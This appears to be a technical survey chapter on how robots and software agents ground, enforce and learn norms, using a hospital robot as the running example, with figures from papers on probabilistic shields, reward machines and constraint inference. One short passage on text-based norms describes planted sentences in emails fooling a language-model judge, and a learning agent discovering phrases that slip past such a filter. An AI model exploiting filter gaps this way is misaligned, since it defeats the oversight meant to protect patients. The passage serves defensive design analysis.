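Neufeld and colleagues could tie "eating" to the characters' coordinates in the Pac-Man game because every counts-as rule linking the two is arithmetic on exact numbers.

Suppose the hospital forbids its robots to trespass in patients' rooms. The chain might run as follows:

1. Being at coordinates (12.4, 3.1) counts as being in room 7.
2. Room 7 counts as a patient's room while somebody is staying there.
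3. Being in a patient's room without permission counts as trespassing.

With a floor plan and an accurate position, the robot can tell whether it is in room 7, and it can check the admissions records to see whether somebody is staying there. Permission is harder to determine, because a nurse may wave the robot in, or the patient may mumble something and fall asleep.

The term "private" is hard to define through such chains because it depends on who is looking and why. The same medical file may be open to a nurse but private when a cleaner opens it. A function could compute the label only if the designer added people's roles and purposes to the state.

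Consent depends on the past and on another person's mind. The patient must have agreed to this particular thing, understood it and not changed her mind, so two moments that look identical to a camera can differ in whether she consents. A designer can count a signed form as consent, which a program can check. But the robot then follows a norm about forms rather than consent, and it will enter a patient's room even if she has changed her mind since signing.

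Adding rules helps only up to a point. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but leaves roller skates and toy cars in doubt. He called this the open texture of rules. Somebody has to decide such cases as they arise. If a supervisor's rules don't mention toy cars, it will admit or exclude them by accident.

### What wrong labels do to the robot

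Suppose a detector at the entrance of the short corridor checks for patients, and the supervisor, which makes no reasoning errors, forbids the corridor whenever the detector raises an alarm. A patient is in the way on 10% of trips. The detector misses 20% of patients and raises a false alarm on 10% of the trips when the corridor is clear.

| In the corridor | Detector | Share of trips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
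| A patient | Alarm | 8% | Justified detour |
| A patient | Silent | 2% | Blocks the patient |
| Nobody | Alarm | 9% | Needless detour |
| Nobody | Silent | 81% | Clear run |

The robot still blocks a patient on 2% of its trips. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one violation in fifty trips is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Better logic can't lower this figure, because each proof is already correct given its labels.

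The usual rewards are 10 for a clear run, 6 for the long corridor and 0 for a blocked patient. The robot averages 9.12 a trip, compared with 9.6 with a perfect detector, and false alarms cause three quarters of the 0.48 difference. A designer who tuned the detector only for reward would therefore be tempted to make it less sensitive, and the robot would block more patients.

Missed patients also go unrecorded, because the supervisor writes a violation report only when it derives a violation, which it cannot do if the label is missing. Unless another sensor detects the patient, the duty to back out and alert a nurse never takes effect either.

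Training makes the problem worse if the penalties come from the same labels. Suppose two short corridors have equally many patients, but one is well lit and the other is so dark that the detector never finds anybody. A norm-guided learner records violations only in the lit corridor, so it learns to use the dark one.

In Waldner and colleagues' tests of a robot arm, errors in locating the cube caused much of the rule-breaking.

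### Shields that reason with probabilities

One response is to give the shield the probability that a label is true instead of a yes or no. That probability differs from the sensor's accuracy because it also depends on how often the label is true. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office with 108 grid cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The sensor detects 99% of coffee machines and stays silent in 99% of the other cells. Its reports of a coffee machine are still correct only 65% of the time, because 106 cells can produce false alarms and only two can produce correct reports.

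For the hospital, the same calculation gives a 47% chance (0.08 / 0.17) that the corridor is not clear when the alarm sounds, so an alarm is more likely to be false than true. When there is no alarm, the chance is still 2.4% (0.02 / 0.83).

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, build such probabilities into the shield. They write the safety rules in ProbLog, a programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities, and the program computes how likely each action is to be safe. In their example, a car has an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle leads to a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield then reweights the policy:

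π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

The divisor is the probability that an action drawn from the original policy is safe, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Actions that are safer than average become more likely and the others less likely. Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every state.

This guarantee can be weak. Suppose the hospital robot's policy takes the short corridor 90% of the time and the detector has just raised an alarm. The robot will block nobody with probability 0.53 in the short corridor and with certainty in the long one, so the shield lowers the probability of taking the short corridor from 90% to 83%. The overall chance of blocking nobody rises from 58% to 61%. A supervisor that treated the alarm as correct would have sent the robot the long way every time.

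Training therefore also adds a safety loss, −log P(safe | s), which pushes the policy itself towards safe actions. Combining this loss with the reweighting led to fewer violations than using either alone. With noisy sensors, the combination had 25.5% fewer violations than the loss alone and 15.5% fewer than the reweighting alone.

The tests covered three simulated tasks: collecting stars near fires, a similar game with moving fires, and a car race in which driving on the grass is a violation. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. The sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99%. Agents with the probabilistic shield committed 51.3% fewer violations than unshielded agents and 24.5% fewer than agents with a shield that rounded each sensor reading to 0 or 1 and rejected unsafe actions.

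Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that rounding harms safety. However, with perfect sensors, where there is nothing to round, their shield still led to 25.7% fewer violations than the rejecting one. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from how the agent learns through the shield rather than from handling uncertain labels.

In the car race, the labels were correct but described only where the grass was, not how fast the car was moving. Even with perfect sensors, the rejecting shield led to 18% more violations than no shield.

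Looking further ahead would help, but it quickly becomes impractical:

| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Size of the compiled program | Evaluation time | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by learning the long-term risk from experience. The agent chooses between options, which are short courses of action such as driving to the next junction. A learned critic estimates the probability that each option will be safe from start to finish, and the shield reweights the options by that probability. On a small city map where the agent sometimes repeated its last move regardless of the action it chose, this led to 98%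 fewer violations than the step-by-step shield when the critic was trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when it was trained along with the policy.

The result assumes correct rules and noise-free sensors, so it covers the risk that the agent skids but not the risk that a label is wrong. Its formula multiplies the safety probabilities of the individual steps, which can misstate the risk when one doubtful label affects several steps. If a robot follows the same blurred shape for ten steps, each with a 3% chance that the shape is a patient, the formula gives a 26% risk. The actual risk is still 3%, because the shape is either a patient at every step or at none.

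### Errors that repeat

Repeated readings cause the same difficulty for norms that extend over time. Two independent readings in the hospital would reduce the share of missed patients from one in five to one in twenty-five. But if a curtain hides a patient from the detector, both readings miss her.

Li and colleagues study uncertain labels with reward machines, which are finite automata that read labels and give a reward on each transition, much like the automata of a restraining bolt. Uncertain labels make the machine's current state uncertain too, so Li and colleagues compare three ways of tracking it. The first rounds every label to true or false. The second keeps a probability for each state of the machine and treats each label as independent new evidence. The third trains a neural network to predict the machine's state from the whole history.

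In one test, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. If it digs in a cell that it believes contains gold with probability 0.3, independent updating gives 0.51 after two attempts and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k. In fact the cell contains gold or it doesn't, so the figure should stay at 0.3. The agents behaved accordingly:

| Task | Rounded labels | Independent updating | Trained on histories |
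|---|---|---|---|
| Bring gold to the depot | Digs up pyrite and leaves | Digs in the same cell repeatedly | Digs in several cells |
| Fetch a parcel without running a red light | Reverses through the red light | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Leave the house once the chores are done | Enters the kitchen and does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Enters the kitchen and does the chores |

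In the traffic light example, the car can break a norm without seeing the light, because its only camera faces forwards and does not show the light when the car reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so the tracker with rounded labels records no violation. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. If the agent waits outside long enough, independent updating raises this probability to nearly one.

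The tracker trained on histories did almost as well as an agent that received the true labels, but it needs more information during training than a norm's designer can usually expect to have. Li and colleagues trained it on 2,000 episodes per task with the correct labels and machine states, and the agents also received the true rewards during training. Each tracker is specific to one reward machine, so a new norm requires a new tracker. Li and colleagues also warn that the tracker may be inaccurate for transitions that rarely occur in the data, and serious violations are likely to be among those.

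In another task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour. All three trackers led to good policies there, because the car could drive closer until there was no doubt that it had reached the pillar. A norm can require such checking directly, for example by obliging the hospital robot to stop and look round the curtain before it enters the corridor.

Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels, while the policy is also learning:

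1. Bayes' rule turns each sensor reading into a probability, as in the coffee example.
2. A program samples several plausible sequences of labels from these probabilities.
3. A logic-learning system looks for a simple machine that fits most of the sequences, at a cost for each one it does not fit.
4. When the machine's predictions no longer match how the episodes end, the system learns a new machine.

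The resulting agents did about as well as agents with handwritten machines, and better than agents that relied on a neural network's memory. The method assumes that the agent always finds out for certain whether an episode succeeded or failed, for instance because a human judges it. To work for a norm, the method would need somebody who notices every violation, and the hospital has no such person.

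The probabilistic logic shield could in principle learn the labels together with the policy, since its gradients also reach the obstacle-recognition network. Yang and colleagues trained their sensors beforehand. If p is the network's estimated probability that an obstacle is in front, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.9p, so the safety loss falls when the policy accelerates less and also when p falls. Without separate examples of real obstacles, joint training can therefore reduce the loss by lowering p even when an obstacle is present.

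### Norms written as text

Agents built on language models act through tool calls, such as a request to send an email or pay an invoice. This removes part of the perception problem, because a program can read a tool call's named fields exactly. But the norms are usually text, and their terms are often hard to tie to what the agent perceives.

AgentSpec, a rule-enforcement system from 2025, gives each rule a trigger, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. ShieldAgent, from the same year, extracts its rules from policy documents. Suppose the hospital's office agent must not send private information about patients outside the hospital without their consent. The trigger is a call to the email tool. A program can reliably check whether the recipient is outside the hospital by comparing two addresses, but a person or another language model has to judge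 whether the text contains private information.

It matters how much of the rule the model judges. In an invented example, the agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 500 are emails to outside addresses and 10 break the norm. The model recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless calls.

| What the model judges | Calls to the model | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
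| Every tool call | 10,000 | 9 | 200 |
| Only emails to outside addresses | 500 | 9 | 10 |

If the model checks every call, about one alarm in 23 is genuine, and a person who has to approve the flagged calls will soon do so without reading them. Having a program check the address first makes about half the alarms genuine and cuts the model's running costs by 95%. The model misses one violation either way.

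Some evidence suggests that language models can supply simple labels. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o pictures of the traffic-light task and asked what colour cell the car was in. Without any training on the task, it was nearly as useful as a network trained on the correct labels. However, the cell's colour was visible in the picture, and an email usually doesn't show whether a patient has consented.

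The prover returns the same verdict for the same facts, and its proof lists the rules that led to it. If a model replaces the prover entirely, the verdict can change with the wording of the case, and the model's explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. The designer also cannot permanently fix the priority between two rules, because the model weighs them again for each verdict.

The model also reads text written by others. If an email contains the sentence "the patient has agreed to this", the model may judge that the patient consented, no matter who added the sentence. An agent that keeps learning while the model judges it may discover such phrases itself, as learners adapt to any filter with gaps. A false statement can also lead a prover to a wrong conclusion, but only if a program has turned it into a fact.

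A model can try to decide whether the word "private" applies to a case nobody foresaw, which a theorem prover can't do. A designer can combine the two by having the model assign probabilities to labels and a logic program handle the rules, exceptions and priorities, as in a probabilistic logic shield. The designer can then test the model on each label separately and change a rule without changing the model.

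Such a program treats the basic facts as independent unless the designer writes rules that connect them. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to an email being private and 0.5 to the patient's consent being missing. The program multiplies these to get a 35% risk of a violation. If both doubts have the same source, such as uncertainty about which patient the email concerns, the true risk could be anywhere between 20% and 50%. A hospital that accepts a risk of up to 40% would then send some emails it ought to stop.

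## Can norms be learned from behaviour and sanctions?

A language model that judges whether an email is private still applies a rule that somebody wrote. But many of a hospital's rules exist only in what its staff do, so a robot would have to work them out by watching, as a new nurse does.

Behaviour rarely has a single explanation. If nobody walks through the hospital chapel on the way to the pharmacy, there may be a rule against it, or the door may be too heavy to make the shortcut worthwhile. If somebody does, she may be breaking a rule, or there may be no rule.

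### Five people and a shortcut

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that a norm forbids the shortcut. It assumes that people avoid the chapel with probability 0.95 if the norm exists and 0.5 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds that the norm exists by

P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm)

Seeing somebody avoid the chapel multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and seeing somebody take the shortcut through it multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. Sanctions such as reprimands are further evidence. The robot assumes that a person who takes the shortcut gets a reprimand with probability 0.5 if the norm exists and 0.01 if it doesn't.

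| What the robot sees | Probability that the norm exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 |
| Five people avoid the chapel | 0.73 |
| Four avoid it and one uses it | 0.13 |
| The same, and the user gets a reprimand | 0.88 |
| The same, and the user gets no reprimand | 0.07 |

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the door is so heavy that 90% of people would avoid the chapel anyway, five avoiders raise the probability only to 0.13. If staff often scold people in the chapel for talking, so that a user gets a reprimand with probability 0.2 even without the norm, the 0.88 falls to 0.27.

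The robot also learns more from watching five people than from watching one person five times. If one nurse always takes the same route for her own reasons, her five trips count as only one piece of evidence, and the probability of a norm rises to 0.17, compared with 0.73 for five people. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) accordingly models norms as constraints that people share.

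### Constraints that explain a detour

The robot could replace the guess about how attractive the shortcut is with a calculation. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an MDP with a known reward and ask which constraints would best explain how people behave in it. (Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers the reward itself from behaviour.) They assume that people mostly choose well but sometimes err, so that a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) has the probability

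P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^R over all the paths that the constraints allow. A constraint removes some paths, and the others become more likely. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without removing any path that somebody took.

Suppose that, based on reward alone, staff would be expected to reach the pharmacy through the chapel on 70% of trips, by the main corridor on 28% and over the roof on 2%, but they always use the main corridor. Banning the chapel raises the probability of each observed trip from 0.28 to 0.93, while banning the roof raises it only to 0.29, so the algorithm bans the chapel first. It keeps adding constraints until the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. Without the threshold, it would forbid everything that nobody did. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use, it stops before banning the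 roof, so if the hospital does forbid the roof, the robot won't learn that rule.

The same thing happened in their test on a 9-by-9 grid. From 100 simulated journeys, the algorithm recovered most of the constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, which hardly anyone would want to do. With fewer than ten journeys and a low threshold, many of the constraints it found were false.

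In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had estimated the reward from walks across the empty floor. The algorithm correctly inferred that the middle was blocked, but it also marked three free cells as blocked. However, the method does not distinguish norms from physical limits. Scobee and Sastry's own examples of constraints include both a speed limit and an engine too weak to accelerate faster. If a porter avoids the stairs because he can't take his trolley on them, a robot that learned from him this way would infer that stairs are forbidden.

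The method also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If one nurse in a thousand walks through the chapel, the algorithm can no longer infer a ban on doing so, whereas the Bayesian calculation only lowers the odds of one. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method to environments with chance events and to estimating how much risk the demonstrators tolerate. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also builds on Scobee and Sastry's likelihood.

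### Temporal norms and their weights

A set of forbidden states and actions cannot express a duty to do one thing before another. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore search for a linear temporal logic formula that explains the demonstrations. They score a formula by its violation cost, the smallest discounted number of steps that must be deleted from a run to make the formula true. They prefer short formulas with a much lower violation cost for the demonstrator than for an agent that acts at random. Their program combines and mutates a population of 100 formulas for 50 generations.

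The first test shows why a learner should take account of actions as well as outcomes. An agent's goal is to be in a good state all the time, but its only useful action, "try", succeeds 1% of the time. In three runs of ten steps, it reached the good state once. The program found the right formula in 2 of 20 searches when it scored formulas by the states that occurred, and in the other 18 it returned a formula that nothing can satisfy. It found the right formula in all 20 searches when it scored them by what the agent's actions were likely to achieve.

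In the second test, a robot had to vacuum until the room was clean, with breaks to recharge. All 20 searches missed this norm and returned "the room is always clean", although the room was never clean during the demonstrations. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that this simpler formula describes the behaviour better because it leads to the same runs. In another environment, however, a robot that had learned the simpler formula could mop the floor instead of vacuuming, which would break the original norm. The search took about nine hours per run for an MDP with 77 states. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Alcaraz cites a proof that finding even one conditional norm with a deadline that correctly sorts a set of runs is NP-complete.

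Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the learner could set the demonstrator new tasks, such as cleaning a room that contains a mop. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes this kind of approach, with the learner asking questions that distinguish between the remaining candidate specifications.

In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz take the formulas as given and look for weights that make their planner for conflicting norms behave like the demonstrator. Each choice only sets a bound on a weight. Their vacuuming robot would have made the same three choices about the puddle and the broken glass if damage to itself had any weight between about 104 and 5,000, where a step with a dirty floor has a weight of 1. Those choices alone therefore don't determine whether the robot should damage itself to prevent, say, a thousand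 steps with a dirty floor.

### Watching a whole group

Early research on norm identification mostly relied on signs of violations. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that this works well when sanctions are common but poorly when agents mostly comply, since a norm that everybody obeys produces no sanctions. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi instead infer what agents are trying to achieve, then look for states that the agents avoid or always pass through on the way.

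Cranefield and his colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in 2016. Their learner compares the odds of each candidate norm with the odds that there is no norm, as in the chapel example, and updates on compliance as well as violations. According to Alcaraz, compliant behaviour emerged after a few observations in their experiments.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, tested a similar idea in a simulated Markov game, which is an MDP with several agents. The four agents ate apples, which grew back more slowly as a nearby river got dirtier. Three of them knew the norms. One norm required cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% dirty, and another forbade taking apples from somebody else's land. The fourth agent had a list of 68 possible norms. After every move, it updated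 the probability of each norm by comparing what the others did with what they would have done if that norm were in force. It counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 0.95.

| Norms in force | Share of them learned after 75 steps | After 300 steps | Share of learned norms that were really in force after 75 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 57% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 37% | 83% | 24% | 18% |
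| 5 | 25% | 83% | 47% | 32% |

Learning was fast compared with earlier methods that had no model of the environment, which needed millions of steps. But judging by the averages, when five norms were in force the learner ended up believing in about thirteen, about nine of which did not exist. Longer observation made this worse. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The learner also judged each norm as though it were the only one, so evidence for a duty that begins at 30% dirt also counted as evidence for one that begins at 40%.

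The learner made the opposite mistake with a duty that was hard to fulfil. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, which meant running after him, and they often failed. After 300 steps the learner's confidence in this norm was only 0.4, because it took the failures as evidence against it.

In another experiment, agents died and newcomers with no knowledge of the norms replaced them. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties tied to a role did not reliably survive when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from.

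Three agents that all began without norms also converged on shared ones by trying out possible norms and watching each other. Many of these norms served no purpose. In the chapel example, two robots that have seen five people avoid the chapel both put the probability of a norm at 0.73, and both might then avoid it to be safe. If each watches the other do so on five trips and counts every trip as new evidence, both reach 0.99 without any further evidence from humans. Robots that learn in the same building would need to exclude each other's behaviour from their data.

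### Learning from punishment

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster et al., 2021) describes agents that can see every punishment in their group. Each agent learns to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved and has a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes. Norms emerged among these agents. However, the motive to join in makes punishments weaker evidence for anyone learning the norms by observation. If ten agents punish somebody because the first one did, their punishments are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

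Punishment is also poor evidence that a rule is useful. In *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents* (2022), Köster and colleagues trained agents in an environment where one kind of berry was poisonous, with a delayed effect. The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when others punished them for eating it. They did better still when the group also punished eating a harmless berry, because they got more practice at enforcing rules. An observer would see the same kind of punishment for both berries and could not tell from this which ban protected anyone.

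### Exceptions leave little evidence

Nobody can violate a permission, so a learner cannot discover one by observing sanctions. Suppose the robot is certain that going through the chapel is prohibited, and it sees a surgeon carry blood through at night without being reprimanded. The hospital may make an exception for blood, for surgeons or for the night shift, or nobody may have been there to object.

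Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO, in which a judge weighs the arguments of several stakeholders, needs somebody to supply each stakeholder's norms and the arguments that lift or restore them. Alcaraz reviews about 35 methods of norm mining from the last 15 years. Some count how often a behaviour occurs and treat it as a norm above some threshold, while others extract norms from contracts, laws or discussions. One tool found norms in the bug reports of software projects with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, so about a quarter of what it reported was wrong and it missed about a quarter of the norms. Agents that learn norms by trial and error have to violate them first. Telling a personal habit from a group's norm by watching a single agent remains an open problem.

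For the exceptions, Alcaraz developed an algorithm called ARIA. It takes a record of decisions and the facts in each case, and builds a graph of arguments that predicts the decisions. With a log of trips past the chapel, it might proceed like this:

1. It starts with a single argument, "avoid the chapel", which gives the wrong prediction whenever somebody carrying blood goes through.
2. It tries adding attacks between arguments and keeps the graph with the fewest errors. Here it adds an attack from "carrying blood" on "avoid the chapel".
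3. If people with blood avoid the chapel during a fire alarm, it adds an attack from "fire alarm" on "carrying blood".

The third step is possible only if the log contains a trip with both blood and an alarm. Otherwise the new attack corrects no prediction, and ARIA discards it. If 2% of trips involve blood and one in a thousand happens during an alarm, both occur together about once in 50,000 trips.

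Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on six public datasets. ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy and the classifier 89.5%. ARIA's lead comes entirely from a heart disease dataset on which the classifier did very badly. On the other five, the classifier averaged 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%, a modest loss of accuracy for a model that people can read. But the datasets cover subjects such as congressional votes, medical diagnoses and wines, so the results show that ARIA can predict labels but offer little evidence about norms.

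Two variants of ARIA were tested on 200 choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Each predicted 98.4% of the test cases, and both would spare two people crossing legally rather than five crossing illegally. In the first variant's graph, this choice depends partly on the two groups having the same number of children. In the second variant's graph, nothing can override the fact that the two people are crossing legally. The variants therefore differ on whether there can be an exception, and their equal accuracy gives a designer no reason to prefer one over the other.

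### A habit, an enforced rule or a duty

Suppose a second person uses the chapel and gets a reprimand. The probability of the norm rises from 0.88 to 0.97, above the threshold that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used. The robot can correctly infer that the staff enforce a rule, but not whether it ought to follow that rule. The chaplain may have asked for quiet, or the porters may want the chapel to themselves for their breaks. The robot would see the same avoidance and reprimands either way, so more observations of this kind would not help. If nurses scold colleagues who report mistakes, the same calculation will support a norm against reporting mistakes.

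For some norms the gap hardly matters. If everybody keeps to the right in a corridor, a robot has good reason to do the same, because people will expect it to. But if a rule protects somebody, or benefits some people at others' expense, common practice is not enough, and somebody with the authority to decide has to endorse the rule. The hospital could review the inferred norms and strike out the porters' norm.

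A designer who cannot have every norm reviewed might let the robot adopt prohibitions on its own but require approval before it acts on a permission. A mistaken ban on the chapel delays the robot by a few minutes, while a mistaken permission to block corridors harms patients. But the harm from false prohibitions also accumulates. An agent that obeyed the supposed ban on moving while the river is more than 55% dirty would stand still just when somebody had to clean it.
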